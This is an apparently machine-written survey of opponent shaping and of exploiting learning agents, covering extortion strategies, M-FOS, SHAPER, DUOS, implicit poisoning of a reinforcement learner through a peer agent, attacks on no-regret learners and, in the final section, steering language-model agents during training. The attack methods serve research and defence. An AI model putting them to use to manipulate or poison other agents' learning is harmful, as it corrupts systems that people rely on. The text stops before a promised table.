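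## Can a player learn to exploit opponents that learn?

In a two-player game, each player's reward depends on what both players do, so an attacker can change what the victim learns by playing differently, without falsifying any rewards. Opponent shaping is the deliberate use of this influence. The moves that teach the opponent also determine the reward of the player doing the shaping, called the shaper, so influencing the opponent can lower the shaper's own score.

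### The games

Most experiments use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the game in which Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA. Both players choose at the same time in each round. Besides the negative payoffs of the LOLA experiments, the literature uses a positive scale:

| Outcome | Negative scale | Positive scale |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | 3 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | 1 each |
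| One player defects alone | 0 for the defector, −3 for the other | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other |

A player always earns more in the current round by defecting, but mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. Scores on one scale don't convert exactly to scores on the other.

A simple policy for this game consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

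In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player that chooses at random with even odds cannot lose on average, so two ideal players would each average 0.

The Coin Game is a similar dilemma played on a small grid, where a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. If both players pick up every coin they can, each scores about 0.

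### Extortion by a fixed strategy

A player can exploit a learner without learning anything itself. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can dictate how the two players' gains divide, whatever the other does. On the positive scale, mutual defection earns 1 per round. An extortioner with factor χ enforces

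s_X − 1 = χ (s_Y − 1)

where s_X and s_Y are the long-run average scores of the extortioner and its opponent. With χ = 3, the extortioner might cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection.

These numbers come from the quantity (extortioner's reward − 1) − 3 × (opponent's reward − 1), which equals −4, −13, 7 and 0 for the four outcomes. Dividing by 26 gives the change in the extortioner's probability of cooperating, measured from 1 if it has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected. In a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The original quantity therefore also averages zero, which is the equation above.

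An opponent that always defects against this strategy earns 1 from mutual defection. An opponent that always cooperates earns 1.91, although the extortioner still defects in 4 out of 11 rounds and earns 3.73. Full cooperation is the opponent's best response. In numerical tests with χ = 5, Press and Dyson found that an opponent that improved its score in small steps reached full cooperation every time, but they did not prove that this always happens. As χ grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 while the opponent's falls towards 1, which would leave the opponent no reason to cooperate.

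The opponent loses out because it adapts and the extortioner does not. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reverse these roles with what they call unbending strategies. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after cooperating alone, 0.8 after defecting alone and 0.2 after mutual defection. Its score always falls twice as far below 3 as its opponent's does. An extortioner with χ = 3 earns only 2.2 against it, but would earn 3 by accepting an equal split. The unbending player gets 1.4 until the extortioner gives way, less than the 1.91 it could have had by submitting.

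According to Chen and Fu, experiments have found that human players often punish extortion at their own expense. But in the laboratory games reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, more than half of the extortionate strategies ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given. Those games were long, and the subjects knew they were playing a computer.

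### The meta-game

A shaper that changes its policy while the opponent learns has more options than a fixed extortioner. M-FOS, the method of *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, learns how to use them by treating the learning opponent as part of its environment. In the resulting meta-game, each step is an episode of the ordinary game. Let uₖ be the shaper's policy in episode k and θₖ the opponent's policy. At each step:

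- the state is the pair of policies from the previous episode, (uₖ₋₁, θₖ₋₁);
- the action is the shaper's next policy, uₖ;
- the reward is the shaper's return in the episode, F(uₖ, θₖ).

In the prisoner's dilemma, a small neural network called the meta-policy maps a state of ten probabilities to an action of five. Training adjusts this network to maximise the total reward over 100 episodes, so losing an early episode is worthwhile if the opponent's later behaviour makes up for it. LOLA, by contrast, usually accounts for only the opponent's next update.

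Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks. They reported the better result for each opponent, on the negative scale:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
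| Two M-FOS players | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS's result against LOLA depends on how M-FOS is trained. When it was trained with PPO, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when it was trained with the genetic algorithm. Against the naive learner, PPO did better than the genetic algorithm, which scored −0.75.

The naive learner's score of −2.14 is lower than any fixed extortioner could make it, since a player that always defects gets at least −2. In the recorded runs, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. The learner takes one gradient step per episode, so it was always adjusting to a policy that M-FOS was about to change.

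Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the delay. Their new opponent received M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best response. M-FOS still earned −0.71, now with a policy that approximated Press and Dyson's extortion. A player can therefore exploit a slow-responding opponent by switching policies, and can use extortion even against one that responds perfectly.

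Matching pennies isolates the second source, because a player that responded perfectly would never lose. Suppose the learner wins when the coins match. If the shaper favours heads, the learner shifts towards heads, and the shaper then switches to tails. M-FOS won an average of 0.20 per round by keeping the learner's strategy changing, while LOLA settled near even odds and won 0.02.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS processes the play from the last batch of episodes, not the opponent's neural network policy, and passes a summary to a second network that chooses the moves. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each.

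### Shaping from memory

M-FOS's most detailed results required the opponent's exact policy, which a real player would rarely know. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) presents SHAPER, which works from its own observations. SHAPER replaces M-FOS's two networks with a single recurrent network, whose internal memory changes after every move. The memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new opponent arrives. SHAPER can use it to reward or punish recent moves within an episode, and it also retains some information about how the opponent is changing across episodes. Evolution strategies train the network on its total score over the opponent's course of learning.

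In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players learn from sampled moves, SHAPER averaged −0.1 per round and the naive learner −2.8. Against the same kind of learner, M-FOS averaged −0.6 and the learner −2.3. SHAPER's result matches the payoffs if the learner always cooperated and SHAPER defected in nine rounds out of ten. The learner could guarantee itself at least −2 per round by always defecting. A shaper whose opponent gets −2 can earn at most −0.5, so SHAPER must have been profiting from the learner's mistakes.

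Khan and colleagues tested whether the memory mattered by stopping the opponent's learning after two episodes. A shaper should detect this and exploit the frozen policy. SHAPER earned −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version whose memory was cleared between episodes.

They also found two flaws in the Coin Game as a test of shaping. First, an experienced shaper could collect the coins before a beginner reached them, so the beginner never learned to play. The shaper could therefore score highly without steering what its opponent learned. Showing each player the grid from its own position fixed this. Second, the current state of the grid often reveals what has just happened, so a shaper may not need memory. For instance, if both players and a coin share a square, one player has almost certainly just taken the other's coin. With the improved view, a shaper without memory earned 5.44 per episode,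 more than SHAPER's 4.63.

When Khan and colleagues extended the Coin Game trials to 5,000 episodes, the learner facing SHAPER was still losing 4.84 per episode.

### Learning an update rule

In SHAPER, one network both chooses the moves and determines how to adapt. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) presents DUOS, which separates these two jobs. An ordinary policy chooses the moves, starting out random against each new opponent. A learned rule, used in place of a hand-designed method such as the policy gradient, updates the policy after every 20-round match.

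For each of the five situations in the prisoner's dilemma (the first round and the four possible previous outcomes), the rule reads:

- how often the situation occurred in the last match;
- how often the opponent cooperated in it;
- DUOS's own probability of cooperating;
- DUOS's own average reward.

The rule also reads DUOS's payoff table and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It has no access to the opponent's policy, parameters, learning rule or payoffs. For each situation, it outputs a number between −1 and 1 and adds it to the log-odds of cooperating. A change of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%. The policy is a small network, and DUOS adjusts the network's weights until it produces the new probabilities.

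Training the rule requires many simulated lifetimes of 100 matches each. In the first stage, training gives 40% of the weight to naive learners, 40% to copies of DUOS, 10% to opponents that nearly always cooperate, and 10% to opponents that nearly always defect. The objective is the average value of DUOS's policies over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, which favours rules that work quickly and keep working.

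Differentiating through both players' learning would produce unstable gradients, so Lee and colleagues treat each update as an action and apply a policy gradient to it. They add random noise to the rule's output and adjust the rule by

(G − b) ∇ log p(y)

Here y is the noisy update, p(y) is its probability density under the rule, and G is the weighted value of all of DUOS's later policies in that lifetime. The baseline b is the average of G over three other lifetimes that began with the same policies. Updates that led to better results than usual become more likely.

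The test against a naive learner used the positive payoff scale. Both players cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the 50th match, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, and DUOS was earning 4.39 per round. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS averaged 3.96 and the learner averaged 0.90, which is less than it would have earned by always defecting. The learner also took larger steps than any DUOS had encountered in training.

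Lee and colleagues then fixed DUOS's policy from the 50th match and used it against the same learner from the first match onward. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds by the end, and DUOS earned 1.37. An extortion strategy of the kind Press and Dyson described would have taught the learner to cooperate without any earlier policies, so the final policy is not one. DUOS's earlier policies had produced the cooperation that the final one exploited. The control does not show how much DUOS was responding to this particular learner. Replaying a sequence of policies recorded against a different learner would test that.

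### The tournament

Lee and colleagues also ran a tournament in five games, the three above and two more matrix games, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and both get nothing if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, the players get 4 each if both hunt a stag, and a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. DUOS played these two games with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

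| Game | DUOS's rank | DUOS's score | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1st of 9 | 2.18 | LOLA, 1.96 |
| Matching pennies | 2nd of 7 | 0.07 | SHAPER, 0.12 |
| Chicken | 3rd of 7 | 1.52 | Reciprocator, 1.56 |
| Stag Hunt | 5th of 7 | 3.42 | M-FOS, 3.67 |
| Coin Game | 3rd of 5 | 0.05 | SHAPER, 0.33 |

The LOLA entrant fitted a model of its opponent instead of reading the opponent's parameters. Reciprocator shapes opponents through an extra reward that depends on their returns. Each game's scores were rescaled so that the worst entrant got 0 and the best got 1. On this scale, DUOS averaged 0.815 over the five games, ahead of SHAPER at 0.713, M-FOS at 0.614 and the naive learner at 0.391.

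DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. Without the naive learner as an opponent, DUOS would still have averaged 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83. However, the ranking depends on which methods take part. DUOS came first in Chicken until SHAPER was added, because SHAPER and M-FOS both drive straight ahead and DUOS does not give way to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues' version of SHAPER scored slightly below what they required of a faithful reproduction, and they excluded two other methods that they could not reproduce.

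DUOS failed to shape its opponents in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations to give each a separate update, so its update rule could only multiply parts of a standard policy-gradient step by numbers between −1 and 1. After training, every multiplier was between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS learned like an ordinary agent. It still earned more than the PPO learner and Reciprocator, but it lost to M-FOS and SHAPER.

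### Training against exploiters

A method that learns from its opponents can also be exploited by them. Lee and colleagues therefore added six rounds of defensive training after the first stage. In each round, they froze the rule and trained a new opponent, the exploiter, to earn as much as possible against it. The exploiter could read DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then resumed training against a mixture that included the exploiters found so far, naive learners, copies of DUOS and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

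They measured the benefit with exploiters that the rule had not been trained against. Exploitability is how much more such an exploiter earns against the rule than a standard strategy does. In matching pennies, it fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round, and it fell in all ten runs. The training also turned narrow average losses to M-FOS and SHAPER into wins. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The new exploiters had the same design as those used in training, so a different kind of attacker might exploit the rule more.

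Resisting exploitation can also conflict with earning a good score. In the Chicken tournament without SHAPER, a rule trained for that game scored 2.11, compared with 1.81 for the rule from the prisoner's dilemma. The Chicken-trained rule scored higher partly because it swerved when an opponent kept going straight. Its exploitability was 0.885, compared with 0.020 for the rule that did not yield.

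### What the shapers can see

| Method | While practising | Once deployed |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | No practice needed | Opponent's payoffs and assumed learning rule; its parameters or a model fitted to its moves |
| M-FOS, matrix games | Both players' policies; own return in each episode | Both players' latest policies |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | The game and both players' rewards | The game and both players' rewards |
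| SHAPER | Own observations; own total score | Own observations, remembered across episodes |
| DUOS, matrix games | Own experience; exact values calculated from both players' policies | Own payoffs and policy; both players' moves and own rewards |

Once deployed, SHAPER and DUOS need only information an ordinary player might see, but they depend on practice opponents that resemble the real opponent. Training DUOS for the prisoner's dilemma took about a million simulated lifetimes, not counting those used to train the exploiters.

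### When shaping helps both players

LOLA's naive opponent gained from being shaped, and the same can happen in more complex games. Khan and colleagues built a harder version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players walk around a grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, which determine how likely they are to cooperate when they confront each other. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode. When SHAPER replaced one of them, it earned 22.44 and the remaining learner earned 21.49. SHAPER picked up most of the "defect" tokens early, which left the learner with "cooperate" tokens and let it discover that cooperating was rewarding.

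Shapers can also cooperate with each other. M-FOS began training with naive learners, which were gradually replaced by a second M-FOS player, and the two largely settled on tit-for-tat. Copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the end of it.

This is surprising at first, because two fixed extortioners end up in mutual defection. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why extortioners that are still learning behave differently in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. An extortioner makes cooperation more rewarding for its opponent, so two extortioners that are both still learning each learn to cooperate more. Naive learners must also be present, because they give each shaper an incentive to switch from pure defection to extortion. In the experiments, mixed groups learned to cooperate, while groups of shapers alone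 kept defecting.

The same account explains why two LOLA players cooperate when each looks a few updates ahead, but both attempt extortion and score lower when each looks many updates ahead.

Meulemans and colleagues also found an error in how M-FOS assigns credit. A learner usually updates its policy from a batch of parallel games, so a move in one game affects the learner's later behaviour in all of them. M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight relative to these later effects. With a corrected policy gradient, shapers extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. When the same networks were trained with the M-FOS update, the whole group defected.

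Cooperation can emerge without any built-in distinction between shapers and naive learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents that adapt to their opponent within a 100-round game while their weights stay fixed. Each agent played half its games against random fixed strategies and half against another learning agent, and had to work out which it was facing. Learning to adapt made the agents open to extortion, and a new agent trained against a frozen one learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents defected. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies shaping to language-model players.

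Cooperation in self-play is weak evidence of how a shaper will treat other opponents. During DUOS's training, both copies were rewarded with the average of their two scores, so neither could benefit by exploiting the other. In the tournament, where mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would have earned 3 each, M-FOS and SHAPER earned 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, and DUOS and SHAPER earned 1.93 and 2.13. Identical shapers can also do badly. In a version of Chicken where each player loses 100 in a crash, Lu and colleagues found that LOLA tries to make its opponent swerve by driving straight ahead, and two LOLA players averaged −85.96.

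## What limits an attacker that can only act as another player?

An attacker that controls only another player can influence the victim only through the effects that player's moves already have on it, so it cannot induce some target policies. With unlimited control over rewards, it could make any policy the victim's best one.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies a victim that shares its environment with a second agent, its peer. The peer normally follows a fixed default policy, and the attacker replaces that policy while the victim trains. The rules of the environment stay the same, but the victim's rewards and next states depend on both agents' actions, so changing the peer's policy changes the problem the victim learns to solve. Mohammadi and colleagues call this implicit poisoning, as opposed to changing rewards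 or transitions directly.

Let π₁⁰ be the peer's default policy and π₂† the target policy for the victim. The attacker looks for a peer policy π₁ that

minimises Cost(π₁, π₁⁰)

subject to the condition that every deterministic victim policy with a return within ε of the best matches π₂† in all the states that π₂† visits.

The size of an attack is how far it moves the peer's action probabilities from the default, so a small attack leaves the peer looking almost normal. The attacker does not need to know the victim's algorithm as long as the victim ends up close to its best response.

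### Targets that no peer can induce

Suppose the peer chooses a or b, and the victim chooses a, b or "pass". The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and r for passing. By default the peer always plays a, so the victim learns to play a. The attacker's goal is to make the victim pass instead.

If the peer plays a with probability p, the victim earns p on average from a and 1 − p from b. One of these is always at least 0.5, so passing can be best by a margin of ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. With r = 0.4, no peer policy can make passing the best action. An attacker with access to the rewards could raise r above 1.

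With r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the peer must keep p between 0.4 and 0.6. The attack that requires the smallest change sets p to 0.6, which lowers the probability of a by 0.4 and raises that of b by 0.4. The total change is 0.8, out of a possible 2.

Mohammadi and colleagues also derived general bounds on the cost. Any successful attack must satisfy

Cost ≥ ½(1 − γ) χ / (‖R‖ + γ‖V‖)

Here χ measures the largest advantage that the attacker has to cancel, as in the direct attacks on rewards, but it is computed with the default peer and no margin. The terms ‖R‖ and ‖V‖ are the largest absolute reward and value. There is also an upper bound for peers that cannot affect the transitions. In the example, the lower bound is 0.15 and the upper bound is 1.6, so they are only a rough guide to the true cost of 0.8.

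### Why feasibility is hard to decide

In larger environments, even finding out whether a suitable peer policy exists can be difficult. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that this question is NP-hard by turning 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an attack. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause contains at least one true literal.

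In the corresponding environment, chance selects a clause and the peer picks one of its literals. If the peer picks x, the victim can take a sure reward or continue to a state where the peer decides how much x is worth, and the target policy is to continue. If the peer picks "not x", the victim can stop with nothing or continue to the same state, and the target policy is to stop. The victim will follow the target policy after x only if the peer makes x worth more than the sure reward, and after "not x" only if the peer makes x worth a negative amount. The peer's policy can't do both, so it must never pick x in one clause and "not x" in another. This is possible exactly when the formula has a solution.

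The problem is difficult in general because the peer's policy affects both the reward the victim receives in a state and how often the victim visits that state. If the peer cannot affect the transitions and the target policy visits every state, the problem becomes a convex program that is easy to solve.

### Searching for a peer policy

Conservative policy search, the first of two algorithms by Mohammadi and colleagues, uses this easier case. It calculates how often the victim would visit each state under the peer's current policy, treats those frequencies as constants, and solves the resulting convex program for a small change to that policy. It then recalculates the frequencies and solves again. The algorithm needs a full model of the environment.

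In one test, the victim restocked a warehouse while the attacker controlled customer demand through a peer agent, aiming to make the victim top up the stock to seven items. Conservative policy search found lower-cost attacks than a version that ignored cost, and it was more reliable than a version that made large changes. The attack became harder when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time, and the search found no solution when the attacker had too little influence.

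The second algorithm trains neural networks for the attacker and a simulated victim in turn, giving the victim five times as many episodes. The attacker's loss combines the departure from the default policy with the amount by which the victim's current policy outperforms the target policy. In one task, the victim moved along a line towards a goal and could not pass the attacker, which was trained to make it stop a short distance away. In another, both moved on a plane, and the victim lost reward when it came too close to the attacker.

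Mohammadi and colleagues trained five attackers for each setting and tested each on five new victims. When the loss put enough weight on the target policy, the trained attackers brought victims closer to it than simple hand-written attackers did. Attackers trained against a simulated victim that learned were more successful on the line, but on the plane they did about as well as attackers trained against a random victim that never learned.

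The attacker's policy stays fixed while the real victim trains, so these experiments do not show whether a peer could do better by changing its behaviour as the victim learns.

### The value of commitment

Research on repeated games compares fixed and changing strategies directly. An attacker and a learner play T rounds of a game with finitely many actions. The papers call the attacker the optimizer, and its goal is a high payoff for itself, whether or not this harms the learner.

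The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, V, which is the most the attacker can earn per round by committing to a mixed strategy (fixed probabilities for its actions) when the learner responds with the action that is best for itself. If several responses are equally good for the learner, the definition assumes it picks the one the attacker prefers. An attacker that knows both players' payoffs can calculate V by solving one linear program for each of the learner's actions.

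Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an attacker can get arbitrarily close to V per round against any no-regret learner in a long enough game. They assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of its other actions does at least as well against everything the attacker might do. The attacker shifts its Stackelberg strategy slightly so that the desired response is the learner's best by a clear margin. Every other response then adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose one in only a vanishing share of rounds.

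Suppose the attacker in the passing game earns 1 whenever the victim passes. If r = 0.7, V is 1, and the attacker can make any no-regret victim pass almost always by playing a and b at random with equal probability. If r = 0.4, V is 0 because passing is never a best response.

### Exploiting a learner that follows past averages

Deng and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes earn more than V by changing its strategy against a mean-based learner. Such a learner rarely chooses an action whose total past payoff is far below another's. One example is multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its total payoff grows.

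The following game is a version of theirs, with 0.1 in place of a small quantity that shrinks as the game gets longer. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the attacker loses 2. At exactly half, Right is a best response and gives the attacker 0 on average. Left also gives it 0, so V is 0.

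Now suppose the attacker plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Attacker plays | Learner plays | Attacker earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

After the first phase, Left has a total of 50 and Mid has −500. Once the switch happens, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, but Mid takes all 500 to catch up with Right. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, although Mid would earn it 1 per round. The attacker averages 0.9 per round. A real mean-based learner switches less abruptly, but Deng and colleagues proved that in their version the attacker's average approaches 1.

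The learner has no regret at the end because it earned 0 in total, and no single action played throughout would have earned more. Right and Mid would each have earned 0, and Left would have earned −450.

### Why low swap regret limits the gain

Swap regret, a stricter measure, is the most the learner could have gained by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, for example by playing Mid every time it played Right. In the game above, that replacement would have earned the learner 450 more, so its swap regret is 450.

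Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T, the attacker cannot average more than V in the long run. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner plays action b, the frequencies of the attacker's actions define a mixed strategy. If b is not a best response to that strategy, the learner would have gained by replacing b with a better response, and this gain counts towards its swap regret. A learner with little swap regret must therefore play best responses in nearly all rounds, and by the definition of V, the attacker cannot average more than V in those rounds.

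In the example, the attacker profits only from rounds when the learner plays Right. If the attacker plays Bottom in a share q of those rounds, it earns 4q − 2 per round on average, and the learner would have gained 2q − 1 per round by switching to Mid. The attacker's total profit therefore can't exceed twice the learner's swap regret.

A learner can get this protection by using a known method to convert a no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that if a learner does not have low swap regret, an attacker can earn more than V against it in some game.

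Ordinary low regret is enough in two cases. In the first, the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so whatever the attacker gains above V appears in the learner's regret. In matching pennies, V is 0, and always playing whichever of heads or tails is better in hindsight never loses on average, so the learner that lost 0.20 per round to M-FOS must have had a regret of at least 0.20 per round.

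Low regret also suffices if the learner has only two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that simply chooses between cooperating and defecting would soon defect almost every time, because defecting earns more against any fixed record of the opponent's moves. Meta-learned players exploited learners that adjusted how they reacted to the previous round. Those learners could gain from cooperating by influencing the opponent's later moves, an effect that ordinary regret doesn't measure.

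### How much can the attacker gain?

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) calculates the most an attacker can earn against any no-regret learner. It finds this maximum with a linear program over all long-run patterns of joint play in which no single fixed action would have earned the learner more. For every game, the paper constructs a no-regret learner against which the attacker reaches this maximum, but the attacker may earn less against common learners.

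The passing game with r = 0.4 shows the difference. Suppose the peer plays a and b equally often on a schedule. A specially built learner could pass in five-sixths of the rounds and match the peer in the rest. It would average 0.5 per round, the same as always playing a or always playing b, so it would have no regret. A mean-based learner would almost never pass, because in hindsight the better of a and b always averages at least 0.5 per round, more than the 0.4 from passing.

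Against a mean-based learner, the attacker can treat the total past payoff of each action as the learner's state and plan a path through these totals. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best path. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best action sequence's payoff, even when the attacker knows the payoffs and the exact learning rule. The result covers a broad class of mean-based learners, but the games used in the proof have more actions as the horizon grows, so it does not rule out finding good plans for small games like the one above.

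In zero-sum games, a much simpler option for the attacker is to play its best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that its total payoff then falls short of the optimum by at most the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an attacker must exploit the learner's specific update rule to extract all the gain that this regret allows.

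### Choosing a learner that is hard to exploit

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning algorithms by their menus. An algorithm's menu is the set of all long-run patterns of joint play that an attacker could produce against it. The pattern in the example, where the learner plays Right only against Bottom, is on the menu of a mean-based learner but not on the menu of a learner with low swap regret.

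All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm offers the attacker at least those options. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved that no other algorithm does at least as well for the learner as a low-swap-regret algorithm against every possible attacker and clearly better against some. Multiplicative weights can be improved on in this way in some games. But a larger menu does not always hurt the learner. In some contracting problems, both sides earn more when the learner is manipulable.

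Protecting several learners at once is harder. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) studied sellers whose pricing algorithms face the owner of a marketplace. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time. Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that jointly remove this incentive, but in every round the sellers must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no seller gains by deviating alone. In general, efficient algorithms can provide both this protection and low regret only if Nash equilibria can also be computed efficiently.

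### Steering a learner with unknown payoffs

An attacker that does not know the learner's payoffs cannot calculate its own Stackelberg strategy. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the attacker might use, some no-regret learner keeps the attacker's payoff below its Stackelberg value V by a constant amount per round in one of the games. The attacker could reach V in both games if it knew which one it was playing.

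An attacker that knows something about the learner's update rule can overcome this obstacle. Suppose the learner has two actions and always shifts its probabilities towards the one that would have been better in the last round. The attacker can use binary search to find the mixed strategy that makes the learner indifferent, testing a strategy at each step and watching which way the learner moves. Ten trials narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The attacker then commits to a strategy slightly on the safe side of that point. If the learner's regret grows like √T, a suitable safety margin keeps the attacker's total loss relative to V on the order of T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

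Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give a similar method for learners that have more actions and use mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods, with settings the attacker knows. The attacker plays each of its actions repeatedly and infers the learner's payoffs from how the learner's action probabilities change. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) instead studies an attacker that receives advice about the learner's algorithm.

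Brown and colleagues had earlier found a way to learn the Stackelberg strategy against any no-regret learner in games where each of the learner's possible best responses is best against a large enough range of the attacker's strategies. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because they assume that the learner's regret stays low throughout the game, while Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar limit only its total at the end. The method can take exponentially long because a mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so each new experiment may have to outweigh all the previous ones. If every experiment doubles the length of the history, 20 experiments make it about a million times as long.

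Low swap regret stops an attacker from earning more than V, but it can make such experiments easier and so help the attacker reach V sooner. Brown and colleagues constructed games in which an attacker needs exponentially many rounds to learn its strategy against a particular mean-based learner, but only polynomially many against any learner with low swap regret.

### From matrix games to deep reinforcement learning

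The theorems about repeated games treat each round as a separate choice from a short list of actions. In a reinforcement-learning task, each action would be a whole policy for an episode, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Regret also compares the learner's choices with alternatives while holding the opponent's moves fixed, but in a longer episode, a different choice could change what the opponent does next. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that low swap regret does not guarantee protection in games with hidden information or several stages.

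Most of the attacks also assume the attacker knows the learner's payoffs. An outsider may not know a deep learner's reward function, and the binary search used on a two-action learner has no obvious counterpart for a network with millions of weights. PPO with a neural network has no general regret guarantee, so an attacker may earn less than V against it, or far more.

The guarantees also concern very long games. If the learner's swap regret in the example were 10√T, the limit on the attacker's average would still be 0.2 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million. Budgets also change the benchmark, because a learner's best response depends on how much it can spend. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) therefore replaces the usual Stackelberg value with one that accounts for spending limits.

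## Can language-model agents be steered while they learn?

A language model generates text one short piece, or token, at a time. It becomes an agent when its output is used to choose actions, such as moves in a game or calls to a software tool. The agent can learn either through reinforcement learning, which changes its weights, or by adapting to its context, the text it is currently processing, while its weights stay fixed.

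An attacker who plays against a model in training supplies some of the experience used for its next update, so the effect can last in the weights after the interaction ends. If the weights are fixed, the attacker can influence only what the model reads, and the effect normally disappears when the model starts again with an empty context, unless the agent has saved notes for later use.

### A shaper and a learner built from the same model

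*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* was the first paper to test opponent shaping between language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, is based on M-FOS and SHAPER. The transformers behind most language models lack SHAPER's recurrent memory, so ShapeLLM writes the memory into the prompt as text.

Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model with about two billion parameters. The researchers trained a small set of added weights and a component that estimates future reward. In each round, the prompt described the payoffs and the model replied with a single token, such as C or D. Any token that wasn't a valid move earned a penalty.

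The naive learner also saw both players' previous moves. After each 20-round episode, PPO updated the learner using five games played in parallel, 100 rounds in total. Five episodes made up a trial. The shaper's prompt also included counts of how often each outcome had occurred during the trial, which gave it indirect evidence of how the learner was changing. PPO updated the shaper only after the whole trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes. As with M-FOS, the shaper could therefore give up reward early to gain more later.

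After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper receives 6 instead of 3 when both players cooperate.

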